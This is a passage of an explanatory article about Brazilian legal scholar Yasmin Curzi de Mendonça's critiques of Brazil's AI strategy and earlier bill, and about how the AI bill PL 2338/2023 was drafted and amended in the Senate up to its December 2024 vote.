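# Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

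## Yasmin Curzi's work on AI regulation before the bill, 2021 to early 2023

Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça is a Brazilian legal scholar who works on the regulation of online platforms and artificial intelligence. PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate AI in Brazil ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill). The president of the Senate introduced it in May 2023, the Senate passed it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies took it up in 2025. Before the bill was introduced, Curzi had criticised Brazilian AI policy at length in two co-written works. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still lacks a strategy*, by Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça, is a report from May 2021, also published in abridged form as *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*. *AI Regulation in Brazil*, by Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022), is a longer article that the journal *Computer Law and Security Review* published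 in 2023. They deal with two predecessors of PL 2338/2023, a government strategy known as the EBIA and an earlier bill, PL 21/2020.

Curzi has degrees in law and social sciences from the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, a master's from PUC-Rio and a doctorate from IESP-UERJ. She has worked since 2019 at the Center for Technology and Society of FGV's law school, where she also became a professor, according to FGV Law School's profile *Yasmin Curzi*. Besides AI law, her fields there include platform regulation, gender and digital democracy. Her co-authors Luca Belli and Walter Gaspar wrote from the same center. From 2024 to 2026 she held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab.

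### How Brazil makes a law, and the law it already had

A Brazilian bill must pass both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, starting in one house and going to the other for review. Mackenzie's *The operation of the Legislative Process* sets out the reviewing house's three options under article 65 of the Constitution. It can approve the text, which sends it to the President to sign or veto, or it can reject or amend the text. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the first house, which considers only the amendments. PL 21/2020 started in the Chamber, so the Senate was its reviewing house. The Chamber is the reviewing house for PL 2338/2023, which started in the Senate.

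Brazil already had a General Data Protection Law, the LGPD, before either bill was introduced. It dates from 2018, and a national authority, the ANPD, enforces it. Two of its articles matter most here, and the ANPD's *Brazilian Data Protection Law (LGPD)* (2018) gives them in English. Article 6 lists the principles for any processing of personal data, including transparency and non-discrimination. Article 20 lets people request the review of a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if it affects their interests. On request, the organisation in charge of the data must also explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision, as far as trade secrets allow. The article does not require a human to carry out the review. Article 4 excludes processing done exclusively for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, and leaves those to separate legislation.

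Article 20 is an example of rights-based regulation because it gives people affected by a system enforceable rights, such as the right to an explanation or a review. Risk-based regulation imposes heavier duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. The usual model is the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Curzi and her co-authors wrote. They describe its four levels: unacceptable uses, which are banned; high risk; limited risk; and minimal risk, which carries no extra duties. The proposal also required certification and registration before a product reached the market. A single statute can use both methods, and much of the later argument over PL 2338/2023 concerns the balance between them.

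### The 2021 report on the national strategy

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation adopted the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA) in April 2021, after holding a public consultation from December 2019 to March 2020. The strategy is about fifty pages long, with nine themes and 73 "strategic actions".

Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça considered the EBIA closer to a letter of intent than to a plan. Their main complaint was that nobody was responsible for it. The ministry's ordinance provided only that the ministry would create governance bodies at some point, whereas the federal decrees on digital transformation and the Internet of Things had each set up a specific body. The EBIA also lacked indicators, although the government's digital transformation strategy had measurable benchmarks for each of its nine themes. Many of the EBIA's "actions" were aims. One was to encourage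 specialised talent to stay in Brazil, without explaining how.

Gaspar and Curzi also thought that the ministry had wasted its consultation. Brasscom, an industry association, had referred the ministry to Singapore's AI framework, which derives good practices from principles, and the association Data Privacy Brasil had referred it to the Toronto Declaration of 2018. Both documents are more detailed than the EBIA. The two researchers found little of that detail in the final text, and little on methods for making AI systems explainable.

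Their one objection to the strategy's substance, rather than its planning, concerned the police. The EBIA cited a study of facial recognition in Brazil by the Igarapé Institute, a think tank, but did not clearly state one of the study's basic conclusions, that video surveillance has a limited effect on crime. The strategy acknowledged the danger of algorithmic discrimination but left the safeguards to unnamed "regulatory bodies". This gap was serious because the LGPD does not cover processing for public security and so would not have filled it.

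An IBM director quoted in the press piece *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante* (2021) defended the EBIA, conceding that it could have been better structured but saying that it contained what it needed to. The official text, in the Diário Oficial da União (2021), also described the strategy as a policy for constant monitoring and adjustment, which is a fair reason to leave some things open. Later events mostly support the critics. The ministry did set up a Governance Committee, which first met in May 2021. But when the strategy's managers later had to choose which actions to pursue, they prioritised one of the fifteen on AI governance, an observatory of AI, according to Cetic.br's *Panorama Setorial da Internet* (2024).

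### The "anti-Collingridge" argument

The longer article extends this criticism from the strategy to Congress and builds it around the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can shape a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in society that its course is hard to change.

Belli and colleagues claim that Brazil gave up the advantages of both early and late regulation. It acted early, when rules could still have shaped the technology, but proposed rules too weak to have much effect. It also made little use of the information already available. They call this an "anti-Collingridge logic" and offer three kinds of evidence for it.

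The paper first examines the consultation on the EBIA, which drew 908 contributions on the government's platform and another 12 sent directly to the ministry. It finds few traces of them in the outcome. The authors' own center was a contributor and had proposed an independent regulator that would review and license algorithmic decision systems, decide what audits they need, and say when a person is owed a fuller explanation or a human review. Curzi co-wrote the 2020 policy paper that contains this proposal. The authors therefore know the consultation firsthand but also have a stake in it, and they do not count how many of the 920 contributions the ministry took up. Their examples are persuasive as far as they go, but the ministry could have read a proposal carefully and still rejected it.

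The second kind of evidence comes from the attendance lists of the Governance Committee's first four meetings. The researchers sorted participants by the interests they represent rather than by legal form, so an industry federation, which is legally a non-profit, counted as business rather than civil society. At the first meeting, 34 people (42%) came from government and 20 (24.7%) from private sector associations, together two thirds of those present. When each institution was counted once, the shares were 34.8% and 26.1%, and the pattern held through the later meetings. The committee met behind closed doors, and the ministry did not explain how it chose whom to invite. The researchers wrote to ask for access and got no answer. The ANPD, the one regulator with a direct stake in personal data, attended only the fourth meeting. It was also absent from the working group on legislation, regulation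 and ethical use, which had met twice by December 2021 and produced nothing concrete.

The attendance lists establish that the body was opaque and that few academics or representatives of non-business civil society took part, though they cannot show who persuaded whom. This is the best-documented part of the article.

The third kind of evidence is legal. PL 21/2020 had only ten articles, and the authors argue that some of them contradict laws already in force. The comparison is easiest to follow side by side, using the Chamber of Deputies' English text of the bill as passed, *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020).

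| Point | Law in force | PL 21/2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | LGPD, art. 6: no processing of personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes | Art. 5: "mitigation of the possibility" of such uses |
| Explanation | LGPD, art. 20: criteria and procedures of an automated decision, on request | Art. 5: general criteria of the system, where there may be a relevant risk to fundamental rights |
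| Liability to consumers | Consumer Protection Code: no need to prove fault | Art. 6: no need to prove fault, within the limit of each agent's participation in the harm |

The article is right that the bill weakens the standard on discrimination, from a ban to a duty to reduce the possibility of it. It is also right that the bill's test for explanation is narrower, though it twice cites the clause as 6.V.c instead of 5.V.c. It is less certain that either change amounts to a direct conflict. Article 4 of the bill names alignment with the LGPD and the Consumer Protection Code among its foundations, so a court could have read the new principles as adding to the old rights rather than replacing them. The more likely harm was years of litigation over which standard applied.

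Consumer law is the weakest of the three. The bill's general rule was fault-based liability, which requires a victim to prove that someone acted with intent or negligence. The paper calls this a *probatio diabolica*, the Roman jurists' term for an impossible proof, because an ordinary person often cannot tell that an AI system was involved, let alone where it failed and who caused the failure. This is a strong objection to the general rule, but the final version exempted consumer relations and public services from that rule, as the paper acknowledges. The limit on each agent's share still applied to consumers, and could leave them having to work out who did what.

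### The case for light regulation

The Chamber passed PL 21/2020 on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15, in a version by its rapporteur, Luísa Canziani, according to TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). Canziani told the Chamber that the text took risk-based management from the European Union and its concepts of AI from the OECD, and that failing to pass it that day would hold back investment. The left-wing PSOL was the only party to vote against it, and complained of too little discussion and too few hearings, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*.

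Fifteen business and technology associations made the fuller argument in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021). They held that a first law on AI should consist of principles, because nobody yet understood the actual risks well enough to write detailed rules, and sector regulators could add those later from concrete cases. They also argued that a law modelled on privacy concerns would fit AI badly, since AI has many uses far removed from personal data, such as oil prospecting and farming. In their view, Brazil needed no new authority or special penalties, because public money was short and the country's constitution, courts and regulators already protected individual rights.

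The first of these points reflects the other side of the Collingridge dilemma, that lawmakers should commit to little when information is scarce. That position is reasonable and doesn't depend on ignoring anyone. The claim about existing law is weaker. If many uses of AI involve no personal data, the LGPD and its article 20 do not cover them, and the public security exception excludes some of the most intrusive uses that do. PL 21/2020 also contained little of the risk-based regulation that its supporters praised. It required the state to weigh risks before intervening and to write specific rules only when "absolutely necessary". In high-risk cases, a public body could ask for information about safety measures, but developers had no duty to assess a risky system beforehand.

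That omission was deliberate, which affects how far the anti-Collingridge argument can go. The Workers' Party (PT) proposed an amendment requiring a prior impact study, open to the public, for high-risk AI projects, but the Chamber voted it down. Since the deputies had this stronger rule before them, the omission looks more like a preference than a lack of information.

The strategy came from a ministry and the bill from Congress, so the ministry's poor use of its consultation cannot by itself explain the bill's weak drafting. Eduardo Bismarck, the deputy who wrote the original bill, presented it in February 2020, before the ministry's consultation had closed and more than a year before the Governance Committee existed. The hearings that Congress did hold changed the text, and the paper credits them with the exceptions on liability. If poor consultation produced PL 5,051/2019, another bill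 then in the Senate, it does not reliably lead to light rules. That bill would have required human oversight of every automated decision, which the paper criticises as needlessly burdensome.

The article shows that weak consultation and weak rules occurred together, but not that one caused the other. A common cause is at least as plausible, since the government and the Chamber both wanted to promote AI and were in a hurry. The manifesto dates Canziani's final version to 28 September, one day before the vote. Five of the manifesto's fifteen signatories also appear in the article's list of members of the EBIA's working group on legislation. Tracing particular proposals from the consultation to the point where officials dropped them, and the reasons they gave, would have tested the causal claim. The article's more modest claim, that Brazil had built channels for gathering knowledge about AI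 and then barely used them, holds without the causal one.

### Lessons from data protection, and the remedies

The most practical part of the article concerns what happened after Brazil passed the LGPD. The law drew heavily on European models and came with its own regulator, the ANPD, but the authors argue that regulation was still in its early phase. Article 20 of the law promises "clear and adequate" information about automated decisions. It was unclear how a company could provide this when a system weighs a vast number of variables. Only the ANPD could settle such questions, and in 2022 it had issued no guidance on them.

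Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, was poorly equipped to oversee AI. It started work in November 2020 and had grown from 36 people to 72 by the time of the article, most of them on loan from other public bodies. According to an informal estimate from its staff, two or three had a technical background. PL 21/2020 created no AI regulator and left the details to existing bodies, so this small office would have had to handle everything about AI and personal data.

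The ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) confirms that the authority started small, with 36 appointed posts and no permanent staff of its own. It gained administrative autonomy in 2022 and became a full regulatory agency in September 2025, which Congress confirmed by law in February 2026, with 200 career posts to fill. Its guidance on AI still came slowly. Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* explains that the ANPD's technical note on article 20, published in May 2025, summarised the answers to a public call for contributions, and nearly three years on the authority was still preparing its rules.

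Belli and colleagues take this experience as a warning that importing a good foreign text does not supply the people and money to apply it. They still treat the EU proposal, American sector rules and China's 2022 regulation of recommendation algorithms as sources of useful parts. They ask that Brazil name who will implement each measure and give them a budget, and that the AI bill, the LGPD and the EBIA share the same principles, concepts and metrics. They also want several liability rules instead of one, depending on the use and risk of the system, its autonomy, the role of each company and the vulnerability of the user.

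They also want more hearings with a wider range of people, and a high-level expert group drawn from different sectors. The Senate had partly done this in February 2022 by setting up a commission of jurists to draft a bill replacing PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills. The authors call the commission a commendable effort and praise its thorough consultation, which they think was probably a response to criticism of its membership, made up entirely of lawyers, none of them black.

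## The jurists' bill of May 2023: rights, risk levels and supervision

The commission of jurists that Belli and colleagues praised wrote the text that became PL 2338/2023. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February 2022. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) lists its eighteen members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, was the chair, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was the rapporteur, responsible for the commission's report. Curzi was not a member, and there is no known statement by her on the bill's text from May to November 2023.

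### The commission's work in 2022

The commission held more than thirty hours of public hearings in April and May 2022, with over fifty specialists from government, business, civil society and universities. *Brazil's path to responsible AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the topics as concepts of AI, its impacts, rights and duties, and supervision. According to the Senado Federal transcript, the speakers on a panel about bias and discrimination included Tarcízio Silva, a Mozilla fellow, and Jamila Venturini of the group Derechos Digitales. An international seminar followed in June.

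Pacheco counts more than seventy experts in all and 102 written submissions, which the commission analysed one by one. The Senate's legislative consultants also surveyed AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. On 6 December 2022, the commission delivered its report of about 900 pages, including a draft bill.

This process was much more open than that of the EBIA's Governance Committee, but the commission's membership remained a weak point. Besides racial diversity, civil society groups wanted regional diversity and experts from other fields, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023). AI affects Brazilians differently depending on their race, income and region. During the pandemic, for example, an algorithm that assessed requests for emergency aid turned down many vulnerable people because of incorrect data.

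Five of the drafters defended their work before senators on 17 October 2023 (transcript in Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). One of them, Fabricio da Mota Alves, acknowledged that the text did not incorporate every interest and view.

Pacheco introduced the draft as a bill of his own in early May 2023. It has 45 articles, where PL 21/2020 had ten.

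### Rights for anyone affected

The bill distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system for the market or for their own service, from operators, who use one for anything other than private, non-commercial purposes. Chapter II gives rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk level.

Some of these rights apply without a threshold. Under article 7, people must receive clear information before they use a system, including that it is automated, what it decides and what part humans play. Under article 8, they can ask for an explanation of a decision, prediction or recommendation. The explanation must be free and understandable, and cover the main factors, the data and their source, and how much the system contributed. It is due within fifteen days, which can be extended once by another fifteen.

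Other rights apply only when a decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on a person's interests. That person can contest the decision (article 9) and ask for a human to review it (article 10). The grounds for contesting a decision include the use of statistically unreliable methods and a failure to adequately consider the person's individuality. The second ground is very broad, since almost any statistical prediction treats a person as a member of a group.

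The bill goes well beyond article 20 of the LGPD, which covers only fully automated decisions. Because the bill also covers recommendations, a company could not avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system suggests. Human review is the rule unless it "proves to be impossible" (Campos Thomaz Advogados' English translation, *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*), in which case the operator must find another effective way to re-examine the decision. Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or where life or physical safety is at risk.

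Article 12 bans systems that may lead to discrimination. The ban also covers indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a group without a reasonable and legitimate justification.

People could enforce all these rights in court, individually or collectively. Collective cases are useful when each person's loss is small. The consumer organisation IDEC had already brought one under consumer law against ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without informed consent. The case cost the company R$500,000, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice.

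### Prohibited and high-risk uses

Article 13 requires every provider to classify its own system before putting it on the market or into service, and to keep a record of the assessment. The supervisory authority can change the classification and penalise a provider for a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment.

Article 14 prohibits three uses as excessive risks:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their own health or safety, or to act against the foundations of the law;
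- exploitation of the vulnerabilities of a specific group, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end;
- universal scoring of people by the state, based on their social behaviour or personality, when it limits access to services or policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

Article 15, in the same part of the bill, restricts continuous remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition by the police. The police could use it only after Congress passed a specific federal law, and only with a judge's authorisation linked to an individual criminal case. The purpose would have to be prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, finding victims or missing people, or responding to a crime in progress. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, the commission had discussed a complete ban but chose this moratorium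 instead.

Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses of AI. Eleven cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and benefits, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the courts, autonomous vehicles that could injure people, health care, biometric identification, and migration and border control. The other three concern criminal and administrative investigations, including predictions of who will commit an offence.

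Under article 18, the authority could add entries to either list. A new use has to meet only one of nine criteria, which is a low bar because one of them is that the system could have a negative impact on rights or on the use of a service. As procedural safeguards, the authority must first consult the sector's regulator and the public, hold a hearing and analyse the regulatory impact. Bruno Bioni, a member of the commission and founder of Data Privacy Brasil, told the senators that this involvement of business, civil society and academia would also make the regulator harder to capture. However, article 18 has no procedure for removing a use that turns out to be harmless.

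### Governance duties and the impact assessment

Article 19 requires basic governance measures for every AI system, including transparency, information security and data management to prevent discriminatory bias. For high-risk systems, article 20 also requires providers and operators to document how the system works, log its operation automatically, test its reliability and make its results explainable. They must also seek an inclusive development team, and the people who supervise the system must be able to override or stop it.

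High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment. The assessors must have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and be functionally independent. Their work has four steps: preparation, identification of risks, mitigation and monitoring. They must record the system's benefits and risks, how likely and how severe the harms are, how many people they could affect, the results of tests for discrimination, and any risk that remains after mitigation. If the harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The assessment continues throughout the system's life, and the public takes part in updating it. Its conclusions go into a public database, with trade secrets protected.

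A company can carry out this assessment itself unless the authority requires outside assessors. Thiago Sombra, another drafter, described this to the senators as co-regulation, which leaves room for companies to develop their own methods as the technology changes. But the quality of the assessments then depends heavily on whether anyone checks them.

Article 21 places further duties on public bodies. They must hold a public consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system, and they must stop using it if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks. The article also requires them to use data tested for discriminatory bias, but it bars them from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity in biometric systems unless a law expressly allows it. This restriction may defeat its own purpose, because it is hard to find out whether a facial recognition system makes more errors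 with black people without recording who is black.

### Liability, supervision and penalties

Article 27 removes the burden of proving fault that PL 21/2020 generally placed on victims. Providers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems are strictly liable, so they must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. For other systems, the bill presumes they were at fault unless they prove otherwise. This partly meets Belli and colleagues' call for varied liability rules.

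Article 32 of the bill leaves the executive to designate an enforcement authority, which would coordinate its work with the existing sector regulators. The bill does not create a new agency, although a news roundup in The Brazilian Report described one linked to the president's office. Mendes called the arrangement a hybrid system. Bioni argued that a central authority and decentralised regulation are compatible, since the authority would set minimum standards and each sector could build on them.

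That is a good answer to those who wanted sector regulators alone, but it leaves the earlier warning about staff and money unresolved, because the bill provides no budget. The ANPD was already considering how the bill would fit with its own work. It held a webinar on the subject on 6 July 2023, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Insights into Brazil’s AI Bill and its Interaction with Data Protection Law*.

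Article 36 caps fines at R$50 million per infraction. A private company's fine also cannot exceed 2% of the revenue, excluding taxes, that it and its corporate group earned in Brazil in the last financial year.

| Revenue in Brazil, excluding taxes | 2% of revenue | Maximum fine per infraction |
|---|---|---|
| R$1 billion | R$20 million | R$20 million |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million |
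| R$4 billion | R$80 million | R$50 million |

For companies with revenue above R$2.5 billion, the maximum fine falls as a share of revenue. At R$4 billion, it is 1.25%. For the largest companies, the authority's power to suspend a system, temporarily or permanently, is probably a greater threat than the fine. A company that develops, supplies or uses a prohibited system faces at least a fine and a partial or total suspension of its activities.

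### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a retailer with R$1 billion in revenue buys a system that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software company that developed the system is the provider, and the retailer is the operator. Article 17 lists candidate screening, so the system is high risk however accurate it is. Bioni used the same example at the Senate hearing and pointed out that a simple website chatbot might use much the same technology but would call for less care.

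Both companies now have the duties in article 20 and must see to the impact assessment. Mendes reminded the senators of Amazon's hiring system, which learned from past decisions favouring men and discriminated against women. The bill would require the software company and the retailer to check the data for that kind of bias and record their test results.

An applicant has the right to know in advance that a system will rank her. If the retailer rejects her, she can ask which factors counted, what data the system used and how much the system influenced the outcome. She can also correct errors in the data, contest the result and ask for a human review, since losing a job opportunity very probably counts as a significant impact on her interests. The reviewer can still reject her, because the bill gives her no right to the job.

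Suppose the system marks applicants down for gaps in employment. This criterion looks neutral but could disadvantage women who stopped work to care for children. If it does, article 12 prohibits it unless the retailer can show a reasonable and legitimate justification. The applicant would struggle to prove indirect discrimination because it shows up across many applications, and the explanation she receives concerns only her own. The pattern might be visible in the system's logs, but Chapter II does not entitle her to see them. An investigation by the authority or a collective lawsuit would be more likely to succeed.

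If she sues for compensation, she has to show that she suffered harm and that the system caused it, but not that either company was at fault. Each company pays to the extent of its participation. The software company might bear most of the cost if its training data caused the bias, and the retailer might if it chose to penalise employment gaps. Each could blame the other, and the bill does not explain how to divide responsibility. Either company escapes liability if it proves that the harm was due entirely to the applicant, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event.

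The retailer could also face a fine of up to R$20 million per infraction, for example for using the system without an impact assessment. The fine would not go to the applicant, and paying it would not release the retailer from compensating her.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

Wilson Center's *AI Regulation Still Lagging In Brazil* points out that the commission presented its report a few days after ChatGPT launched. By May 2023, The Brazilian Report was reporting experts' concern that the bill predated the boom in large language models and might be ineffective against the problems these models raised.

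The objection is partly right. The retailer in the example would have the same duties if it screened CVs with a language model, because the high-risk list is organised by use rather than technology. The rules are harder to apply to the developer of the underlying model. Article 13 requires providers of general-purpose systems to include the "purposes or applications indicated" in their assessment, but a model that can write almost anything has no definite list of purposes. The high-risk list also has no entry for mass disinformation.

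The drafters largely conceded the point. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Kira (2023) hoped a new version of the bill would add rules for generative AI, a more detailed risk classification and instructions on how people can exercise their rights. Sombra suggested that labels and watermarks could help establish what each developer in the chain was responsible for.

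Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo who also served on the commission, was more concerned about investment. Developing a large foundation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Maranhão wanted Brazil to develop its own, particularly in Portuguese, instead of only applying foreign ones. The bill included a supervised testing regime, known as a regulatory sandbox, and a copyright exception for text and data mining. Maranhão proposed adding more flexible public procurement, public funding for computing power and easier cooperation between universities and industry. He said the commission had considered such rules but left them out.

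Maranhão also reported a complaint from supporters of PL 21/2020 that such detailed governance rules could hold back investment. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) described Brazil as preparing the most stringent version of the EU's AI Act, since many of the bill's duties apply to all AI systems. That description is fair for the bill's scope but less so for its fines, whose cap was worth about US$10 million at the time. Bioni replied that a principle such as non-discrimination achieves nothing without rights and procedures to put it into practice. His argument justifies some detail, but it does not show that a small company could afford to comply with all of it. Sombra acknowledged that Brazilian developers and start-ups still knew little about how the bill would affect them.

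In a technical note for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) supported the bill but thought it needed more work on facial recognition, public security, the choice of authority and the excessive-risk category. They proposed making the protection of children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups one of the law's foundations. They also wanted the law to presume that any individual facing an automated decision is the vulnerable party.

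Facial recognition was their clearest example. According to Mendes and Kira, 90% of the people arrested through it in Brazil in 2019 were black. Azevedo and colleagues put the black and mixed-race share of the population, which Brazilian statistics often combine, at about 56% in 2021. The gap is large, but it could come from the technology's errors, from where the police put their cameras and whom they were already looking for, or from both. Either explanation would be a reason for caution, but better accuracy would solve only the problem of errors.

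Mendes used the same figure to argue for the bill, and said reducing discrimination was one of its main aims. Pacheco wrote in his justification that the bill takes its definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. Several articles, including those on prohibited uses and on new high-risk uses, also mention vulnerable groups. The coalition's proposed foundation would therefore have given courts a stronger basis for interpreting the law, but a full ban on live facial recognition would have changed much more in practice.

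At the October hearing, Senator Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the temporary committee examining the bill, complained that the criticism he heard was too general. He said one critic had talked to him for five minutes without being able to suggest a solution. The complaint was unfair to the coalition, whose August note set out its proposed wording beside the original text.

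## Changes in the Senate and the vote of December 2024

The Senate created its temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request, according to a report by the committee's rapporteur, Gomes. The committee spent more than a year rewriting the jurists' bill. The final text kept the risk levels, the rights for people affected and the coordinating authority. But it made the first risk assessment voluntary, dropped a plan to treat social media algorithms as high risk, and required payment for authors whose works train AI systems.

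Curzi has no known statement on the bill from December 2023 to mid-March 2025. She wrote an article dated 17 December for the website Bot Populi, but her profile there gives neither its year nor its subject, so nothing ties it to the bill. *Gender and Online Politics* (Mendonça, Gomes et al., 2024), a preprint Curzi wrote with three co-authors, is about political violence against women online. The 2022 article by Belli, Gaspar and Curzi contains several demands that the Senate text can be measured against, but it doesn't show what she thought of that text.

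### Drafts and postponements

Senator Marcos Pontes, who had been minister of science when the ministry adopted the EBIA, filed a complete replacement for the bill on 28 November 2023. His version dropped the chapters on rights and governance, which contained much of what distinguished the jurists' bill from PL 21/2020. Gomes accepted parts of Pontes's version in June 2024 but kept rights and governance in the bill.

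In February 2024, the Senate grouped ten AI bills, including PL 21/2020, so that the committee could examine them together. Gomes released a preliminary text on 24 April and took comments until 9 May, according to KLA Advogados' *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Senate's official record of Pacheco's bill shows that Gomes filed a full report on 7 June and a new one on 18 June, when senators asked for more time. Hearings followed on 1, 2 and 3 July, with speakers from Google, the banking federation Febraban, the trade union confederation CUT and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. On 9 July, the committee postponed the discussion and the vote at Senator Marcos Rogério's request.

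Brasil de Fato, a news site, blamed the failed vote on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and on resistance from the right. Gomes and Marcos Rogério both belonged to the opposition Liberal Party, so Gomes was negotiating with his own side as well as with the government.

The bill came back on 28 November 2024. Gomes had by then produced a preliminary text and four reports, and the Senate had extended the committee's term five times, according to Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), the transcript of that day's meeting. Gomes told the senators that they faced the Collingridge dilemma, which Belli and colleagues had used to criticise Brazil's earlier efforts. The committee had received more than 2,000 pages of contributions, and Martins (2025), in *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, counts 14 public hearings. One senator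 credited Gomes with more than 80 hearings, which can't refer to the committee alone, since it met only 24 times.

Senators filed 198 amendments in the committee. The final text incorporated 85 of them, according to Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). The minutes list 27 as accepted in full and 58 in part, with one amendment on both lists.

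Gomes explained most of these decisions in public, so many of the changes have a known sponsor and a stated reason. Who wrote the amendments is less clear. The Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024) reports that Senate sources told the news outlet Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting them. Martins reports that a group of senators met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington in March 2024, and that two of the senators later filed dozens of amendments, some in identical language, which suggests a common author but doesn't identify one. When Núcleo asked for the names of outside visitors during the committee's last meetings, the Senate refused, citing the LGPD. The CTIA met in public, unlike the EBIA's Governance Committee.

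### Risk assessment and individual rights

The table compares the two versions on the points where the change is easiest to state.

| Subject | Jurists' bill, May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every provider | Voluntary good practice |
| Prohibited uses | Three | Additions include systems for child sexual abuse material and autonomous weapons |
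| High-risk list | Fourteen uses, open to additions | Still open, with a stronger duty to justify additions |
| General-purpose AI | Provider's assessment includes the indicated purposes | Specific duties where there is systemic risk |
| Copyright | Exception for text and data mining | Disclosure of works used, authors' veto and payment |
| Coordinating authority | Chosen later by the executive | ANPD |

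Gomes argued that a voluntary assessment, with incentives for companies that carry one out, would encourage them to manage risks actively instead of merely complying. On 5 December he said the committee had relaxed the rules on assessment out of respect for economic freedom (transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024)). High-risk systems still need an algorithmic impact assessment, but he accepted parts of ten amendments from six senators to remove requirements from it that he considered excessive.

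The weakness of this arrangement is that the heavier duties depend on someone noticing that a system is high risk. The jurists' bill required every provider to check its system's risk and keep a record, and the authority could penalise a false one. A company that skips the voluntary assessment produces no such record, so the authority would have to find the system by other means, such as a complaint or an inspection.

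The Senate text also ties individual rights more closely to risk. Article 6 covers people affected by high-risk systems, and Martins describes the right to human review of an automated decision as part of the high-risk rules. The jurists had proposed human review of any decision with a significant impact, whatever the system's risk level. Hiring is still on the high-risk list, so the rejected job applicant from the earlier example should keep her right to a review. A person affected by an unlisted system might have to rely on article 20 of the LGPD, which does not guarantee a human reviewer. Gomes said that a minimum set of rights and general duties would still apply at every risk level.

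The bill now exempts research, testing and development until a system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption does not cover tests in real conditions, so a company that used a hiring system on real applicants could not avoid the law by calling it a trial.

### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The new ban on systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material met little resistance. Senator Alessandro Vieira had proposed stronger protection for children, and Gomes put the ban in article 13.

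The high-risk list was more contentious. According to the Pulitzer Center, the CNI and technology companies wanted a closed list, so that regulators could act only on uses named in the law. The Ministry of Development, Industry and Trade also wanted more legal certainty for investors. The government's official position, however, was that regulators should be able to add uses as the technology developed.

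Gomes sided with the government on this point. He argued that a closed list would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. To limit the regulators' discretion, he accepted part of an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus that strengthened their duty to give reasons and account for their decisions. This is a sensible compromise because businesses can challenge a badly reasoned addition, and Congress doesn't have to pass a new law for every new use.

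Another concession is harder to defend. At the request of Senator Izalci Lucas, Gomes removed large scale as a criterion for high risk, on the grounds that most AI systems train on large amounts of data, so the criterion would burden too many of them. But at the same meeting, Gomes described the criterion as the scale of a system's *use*. The number of people a system affects influences how much harm it can do, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

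### Social media algorithms

The jurists' list of high-risk uses did not include social media. A later draft by Gomes added the AI systems of internet applications, which covered the algorithms that platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Instagram use to recommend and distribute content. In early December 2024, Gomes removed these systems from the list after amendments from Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas.

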